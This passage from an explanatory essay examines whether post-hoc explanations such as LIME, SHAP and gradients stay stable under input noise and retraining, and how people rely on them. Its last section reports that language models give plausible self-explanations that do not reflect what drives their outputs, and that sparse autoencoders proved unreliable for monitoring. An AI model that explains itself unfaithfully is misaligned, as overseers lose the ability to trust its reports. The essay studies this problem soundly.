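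In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built versions of LIME and SHAP, called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that report this noise. Both attach a 95% credible interval to every score, which narrows as the number of copies grows. They separately estimate how badly a straight line fits the model near the input, which more copies can't fix. On bail data, intervals from 100 copies contained the score from 10,000 copies 95.5% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9% for BayesSHAP. The method can also estimate how many copies are needed for a given precision. In an example from Slack's slides, *Post Hoc Explanations For ML* (2022), an interval 0.01 wide takes 7,634 copies. The Bayesian versions were 53% more stable on average by the Lipschitz ratio, though BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on German credit data. Given the same copies, BayesLIME's central estimate is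 identical to LIME's score, so the gain presumably came from the new versions favoring copies whose predictions are most uncertain.

### Retraining the model

All these tests keep the model fixed. Meyer and colleagues asked what determines how much an explanation changes when the model is retrained. In their example, a loan applicant increases their income, but then finds that the bank's new model puts more weight on credit score. The researchers derive a bound on the change in input gradients in two steps.

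The first step limits how far the model's weights move, from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$:

$$\lVert \theta_2 - \theta_1 \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{L}\, d}{\gamma}} + C.$$

Here $d$ is the size of the data shift, computed by pairing each old data point with a new one so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how sharply the old model responds to changes in its input, $C$ is a small constant, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. If nothing else changes, doubling the shift raises the square-root term by 41%, and quadrupling the weight decay halves that term.

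The second step multiplies this movement by the gradients' sensitivity to the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, that sensitivity depends on the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies. ReLU, a common choice, has a sharp corner at zero. Softplus rounds that corner, and its parameter $\beta$ sets how tight the bend is.

The derivation assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum and that retraining starts from the old weights. Its distance $d$ compares only inputs, so it doesn't measure the change when a recession makes the same kinds of applicant default more often. Meyer and colleagues intend the bound as a guide to which training choices help, not as a numerical estimate.

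Their experiments used five-layer networks and three datasets: national life expectancy figures from the World Health Organization (WHO), the HELOC credit data and the Adult census data. For WHO, they trained one model on figures from before 2012 and another on the full set. For the other two, they added a little random noise to the training data and retrained from scratch. The table shows how often an explanation's top five features and their signs were the same for both models. For HELOC, it also gives the average share of the five that matched.

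| Method | HELOC, all five match | HELOC, average share | WHO, all five match | Adult, all five match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 90% | 94% | 90% | 94% |
| SHAP | 9% | 70% | 5% | 32% |
| LIME | 7% | 66% | 6% | 84% |
| Input gradients | 1% | 55% | 3% | 38% |

On HELOC, an applicant who received a LIME explanation would almost never get the same five reasons from the new model, but on average about two thirds of them would stay the same. Agreement is easier on Adult, which has only six features. Some of the change in LIME and SHAP may come from their own sampling rather than the retraining, but plain gradients have no sampling noise and did worst on HELOC.

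On the WHO data, a little weight decay reduced the average change in the gradient from 0.295 to 0.150, and ten times as much reduced it to 0.003. Part of this drop may occur because weight decay tends to shrink the gradients themselves. But agreement on the top five features also rose, which a change of scale can't explain. With the smaller amount of weight decay, replacing ReLU with a gently curved softplus reduced the average change further, from 0.150 to 0.076.

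Meyer and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to use softplus with the lowest workable $\beta$ and the most weight decay that doesn't hurt accuracy. They also advise continuing to train the old model where possible. On the WHO data, this moved the weights by 1.53 on average, compared with 3.50 when training from scratch, though the difference in the gradients was smaller (0.122 compared with 0.150). Lower learning rates, larger batches and shorter training also helped.

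Some of this advice should improve input stability too. For a single-layer model, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, the gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$. It changes between two inputs by at most the maximum curvature of $H$ times $\lVert w \rVert^2$ times the distance between the inputs. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses this model to show that activation curvature and weight size control the stability of gradient explanations.

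### Whether a changed model should get a changed explanation

One could object that stability under retraining is the wrong goal. If the new model relies on credit score instead, the old explanation, based on income, is false, and the applicant is better off knowing about the change.

The objection holds for methods that keep the explanation steady while the model changes. Weight decay and softplus instead keep the new model close to the old one, so a faithful explanation is less likely to change. But if borrowers' behaviour has really changed, a bank that limits how much its model changes may make worse decisions. Only the bank can use these methods, since applicants and outside auditors have no say in how it trains the model.

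The objection is stronger against choosing SmoothGrad for its 90%, because that choice changes the explanation but not the model. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove that a larger $\sigma$ lowers a bound on how much SmoothGrad depends on the particular training data. Their bound on its distance from the plain gradient grows in proportion to $\sigma$. They also trained networks on two separate parts of a large photograph collection. The networks' SmoothGrad maps of the same photograph agreed better than their plain gradient maps did, but could look very different from either network's plain gradient map. They suggest less smoothing for debugging and more for discovering general patterns.

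The HELOC results also show that one can't call a model's explanations stable without naming the method, since agreement between the same pairs of models was 90% with one method and 1% with another. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) makes this argument for medical images. In its example, a network detects COVID-19 pneumonia equally well before and after further training, but the heat map moves to different parts of the lung scan. Nobody can tell from one method alone whether the network's reasoning changed or the method reacted to an irrelevant difference.

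### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, quantify sampling noise in a way that a reader of explanations could use. They run an explanation method 50 times on the same input and record the spread of each feature's score. Their *k-stability* is the number of features, counting from the top, whose spreads overlap so little that their order can be trusted. If it is 2, a loan officer can rely on the order of the top two reasons but not the order of the rest. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's k-stability was at least as high as LIME's for every input tested on two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs on two others. The measure can't detect other kinds of instability. For example, plain gradients are the same on every run, even if they differ greatly between similar applicants.

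Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask instead whether the features an explanation selects are enough to determine the prediction. They show the model only the selected features, then reveal up to $r$ more at random, and record how often the prediction stays the same. In one example, the model recognised a loggerhead turtle from only the patches of a photograph that LIME selected, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef". Estimating this rate to within 0.1 with 90% confidence takes 150 random trials, regardless of the number of features.

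LIME and SHAP scored better than the gradient-based methods on image models by this measure, although they had generally done worse in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tests. On a language model, the methods were hard to tell apart. The measure can also be maximized trivially, since an explanation that selects every feature leaves nothing to reveal and scores 100%, so Jin and colleagues limit every method to a quarter of the features.

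The index of Sengupta and colleagues covers input noise, model updates and change over time, and adds a test for redundant features. If a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, merging the two columns shouldn't change which factors look important. They tested integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, on an image classifier. It scored 0.99 for both input noise and model updates but 0.81 for redundancy, and it mainly highlighted edges. Another method, MCIR, had zero instability in their main comparison on three other datasets. According to a footnote, those zeros hold by construction, so, like the constant explanation's perfect score, they are not evidence that the method describes the model.

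## Whether unstable explanations undermine trust and oversight

Unstable explanations do harm only if somebody acts on them. Lakkaraju's argument that they do has three steps:

1. People decide whether to trust or deploy a model from its explanation.
2. A fragile explanation does not report what the model does.
3. A fragile explanation therefore gives people bad grounds for their decision.

Lakkaraju doesn't set the argument out in this form, but each step has a source. In the 2023 slides, she says explanations are used to decide whether to trust a single prediction and to vet a model before deployment. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an undated interview with the fellowship programme that supports her, she says that doctors and loan officers need to know the factors behind a prediction to decide whether to overrule it. She thinks a decision needs an explanation only when the tool will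 sometimes be wrong and a person has to answer for the result.

In *Towards Robust and Reliable Model Explanations*, the abstract of a talk at Cambridge, Lakkaraju (2021) calls LIME and SHAP "brittle, unstable". Lakkaraju and Bastani list instability among the problems that make explanations more likely to mislead a decision maker into trusting a bad model. The TWIML podcast episode *AI for High-Stakes Decision-Making with Hima Lakkaraju* (2020) also covers people's tendency to trust whatever a computer produces, which would make misleading explanations more dangerous.

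The claim that a fragile explanation doesn't describe what the model does is strictly true only when a method gives different explanations for the same applicant and the same model, since at most one of them can be right. When two similar applicants get different explanations, both may be right, as Ghorbani and colleagues noted. An explanation that no longer holds after the model is retrained was still true when the bank gave it. The argument is therefore strongest against sampling noise, which is also the easiest kind of instability to reduce.

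### The law-student study

The main evidence that people judge models by their explanations is an experiment that Lakkaraju and Bastani ran in 2019 and published in 2020. They asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of 37 features a bail model should and shouldn't use. Race and gender were the students' clear choices for exclusion, and they most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

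The experimenters then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could show it directly to some participants as a baseline. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model "enough to deploy it".

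| What participants saw | Fidelity | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation naming race, gender and the expected features | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation naming none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation naming the expected features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

All the participants had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The reasons they gave afterwards were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. Fidelity did not prevent people from being misled, since the explanations that misled them matched the model almost as often as the one that didn't.

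Judging by the percentages, each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% is presumably one person out of eleven and 88% is eight out of nine. A gap as large as the one between these two groups would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. But the gap between 70% and 88% is only one or two people, so there is little support for Lakkaraju and Bastani's suggestion that naming the expected features raised trust further.

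The finding that explanations drive trust is also partly a result of the study's design, because participants were asked to base their answers on the explanation. A court buying a bail model could also ask for its error rates by race, and might then give the explanation less weight. The study also tested how people vet a whole model, rather than how they overrule single predictions, which is what Lakkaraju describes in the interview.

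### From misleading explanations to unstable ones

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested misleading explanations. Each participant saw one fixed explanation of the model, and the experiment did not vary its stability, so the claim that unstable explanations lead to misplaced trust is an inference.

The inference is plausible, but instability differs from deception. A misleading explanation leaves out race every time, while an unstable one may mention race for one defendant and omit it for the next, so it can produce unwarranted suspicion as well as unwarranted trust. An auditor can also detect the inconsistency by reading several explanations. If a model always uses race but only 30% of the explanations mention it, an auditor who reads one has a 70% chance of seeing no mention of race. That chance falls to about 3% with ten explanations, if they vary independently. Instability is therefore most dangerous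 for people who see only one explanation, such as a refused loan applicant.

A small follow-up gave a consistent result. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore several explanations of the same model using MUSE, which could show them how the model treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to 64%. The students' ability to ask about race directly may also have mattered more than the number of explanations they saw.

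Seeing conflicting explanations doesn't always make people cautious either. In the 2023 slides, Lakkaraju describes interviews with 25 data scientists, 84% of whom said they often found that explanation methods disagreed. In a related online study, 25 users had to choose between conflicting explanations. They based about a third of their choices on a method's theory or publication date, and another third (32%) on which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because the most reassuring explanation of a biased model may be the one that leaves out the bias. These conflicts were between methods, but someone faces a similar choice when one method gives different explanations for two near-identical applicants.

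To test Lakkaraju's argument directly, researchers could give people explanations that change under trivial alterations and measure whether those people trust bad models more or good models less.

### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by using readable models instead of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. A readable model serves as its own explanation, so there is no separate account of it that could be unstable or false. Rudin and Lakkaraju have written several papers together, including one in 2017 on readable rules for choosing treatments, so they disagree less about the value of readable models than about how often people can use them.

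Rudin explained her reasons to Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. Early in her career she tried to predict weaknesses in New York's power grid with a black box, and its recommendations for repairs made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the engineers could read them and point out errors in both the models and the data. Accuracy rose above what the black boxes had achieved. More generally, Rudin argues that data on loans, crime and many health problems are too noisy to support complex models. Noise makes it hard to distinguish simple models from complex ones statistically, and she and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, simple models then perform as well as complex ones.

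One of Lakkaraju's two replies is that accuracy may suffer with readable models in certain settings. This is hard to dispute for photographs or text, but it is weakest for bail records, credit files and patient records, the kind of data she used most from 2019 to 2023. Someone who accepts Rudin's argument could say that most of the models in her experiments on these data should have been readable to begin with. That wouldn't invalidate the experiments as tests of explanation methods, but it would mean that people need the methods in fewer cases.

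Her other reply is that the model may be proprietary. She developed this point in a panel discussion on AI safety whose transcript MIT CSAIL published. She said that full access to a model is preferable, but companies increasingly keep their models closed, so auditors need methods that work from queries alone. Auditors can use such methods to form hypotheses about a model's behaviour, which someone with fuller access could then verify.

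This is a good answer for auditors, and it lowers the standard an explanation has to meet, because a hypothesis can be somewhat unstable and still be worth checking. It is less help to a defendant or a loan applicant, who gets the explanation but can't check it. It doesn't really answer Rudin either, since she is addressing the people who build and buy models, and a buyer such as a court can refuse a secret one.

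Rudin's work also suggests why retraining changes explanations. Many datasets have a large *Rashomon set*, a collection of very different models that fit the data about equally well. If the set is large, a slight change in the data can presumably lead training to a different model in it, and a faithful explanation will then change too. Rudin recommends examining the whole set to find which variables matter to all, some or none of the good models. This should be a steadier guide to what matters in the data than any single model's explanation. But an applicant refused by a bank needs to know what that bank's model used, which examining the whole set can't show.

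### Whether instability is unavoidable

A more fundamental objection is that post-hoc explanations are beyond repair. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that instability is "a structural consequence of approximating a complex function with a simpler surrogate" rather than a flaw in particular methods. He considers an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases worse than none, because it gives a false impression of transparency. He adds that a person who disputes a LIME explanation is disputing an approximation built by a different system, not the model's own reasoning.

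The law-student study can't show whether a bad explanation is worse than none, because every participant saw either an explanation or the model itself. The claim about structure, taken literally, conflicts with the 2021 smoothness theorem, because C-LIME's straight line is a simple approximation of a complex model but is stable with enough samples.

But C-LIME can gain that stability by averaging over applicants whom the model treats differently, so Leonelli's objection still holds in a weaker form. When a model's behaviour changes sharply between similar applicants, no explanation can be both stable and accurate for each of them.

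Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make the limits more precise in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions the model might be and keep those that give the applicant the same prediction. From these, they keep only the functions that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if this last step leaves a less complex set, where complexity means roughly how well the functions in the set can fit random noise.

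Plain gradients fail this test if the model is known only to be differentiable. A function can have any slope at one point and still do almost anything a short distance away, so a loan applicant who learns the exact gradient for income still can't infer how a raise of 50 dollars would change the model's output. SHAP fails in the same way for decision trees of unrestricted depth.

Passing requires either a simple enough model, such as one with small gradients and little curvature or a tree with few levels, or an explanation that comes with an assurance that it holds throughout a neighbourhood and not just at one point. The second condition supports Lakkaraju's emphasis on stability, but it requires more than her theorem provides, since neighbouring applicants can get similar scores that are wrong.

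A smoother model would help, but only its owner can train one, for example with the methods that Meyer and colleagues recommend. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose how smooth or simple their models are, or supply explanations for whole regions. They doubt that today's local methods can, without such additions, satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Lakkaraju makes a similar point about regulation in general, telling AI2050 that the rules call for explanations that researchers don't yet have the tools to provide.

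Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model with useful local explanations everywhere must already be simple. One could then just use a simple model, which sounds like Rudin's position. But a network with little curvature may be simple in the mathematical sense and still have far too many weights for anyone to read, so people may be able to explain some models that they can't read.

### Language models

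Since about 2023, Lakkaraju has shifted her attention to language models, which can explain themselves in fluent prose. The models produce these explanations themselves, whereas the post-hoc explanations in her earlier papers came from a separate method. In the interview with AI2050, she calls such models "deceptively explainable". She says that doctors find a model's explanation convincing because it names the features they would have used, but that the model's output stays the same when researchers change the values of those features. She attributes this partly to training on human preferences, which rewards answers that people like. The interview gives no figures, so this is her account of what she has seen, not a measured result.

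The danger she describes here can arise even when explanations are stable, because a model could give the same false explanation every time. It is closer to the law-student study, in which people trusted a model because its explanation named what they hoped to find. This suggests that the claim about people's reliance on explanations will hold up better than the emphasis on fragility. Her recent research has also moved toward faithfulness. On a panel hosted by MIT CSAIL, she said that getting models to explain themselves faithfully had proved harder than her group expected. ML Anthology's publication list, *Lakkaraju, Himabindu*, includes a 2025 paper on measuring the faithfulness of the drafts that reasoning models write before they answer.

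Measuring faithfulness is difficult because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. It treats validating these tests as an open problem. Someone who oversees a language model and suspects that an explanation is false therefore has no agreed way to confirm it.

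A plausible explanation is not necessarily one to trust. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. This goes further than BayesLIME, one of the two remedies in Lakkaraju's Cambridge talk. BayesLIME's credible intervals mainly measure the noise from limited sampling.

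Tools that read a model's internal activity don't rely on what the model writes about itself, but they have robustness problems too. Sparse autoencoders, for example, split a model's activations into readable concepts. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Li, Srinivas and colleagues, including Lakkaraju, found that the autoencoders were not robust enough to be relied on for monitoring.

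Rudin's alternative seems hardest to apply here. Leonelli argues that language models have removed the choice between readable models and black boxes in many domains, since "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". He proposes having a readable probability model make the decision and using the language model only to translate between that model and ordinary text. The design is untested, and he acknowledges that the translation step remains unsolved.

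Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give some reason to think the choice is still open. They trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters whose final step adds up contributions from a layer of labelled concepts, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to an output. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the loss in performance from the added structure did not grow with scale.

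This weakens the claim that people must give up much accuracy to get a readable model, at least at this size. But Steerling-8B is readable in a narrower sense than Rudin's simple models. Although the sum over concepts is exact, an ordinary neural network still decides which concepts are present, and a loan officer could not follow that part any better than before.
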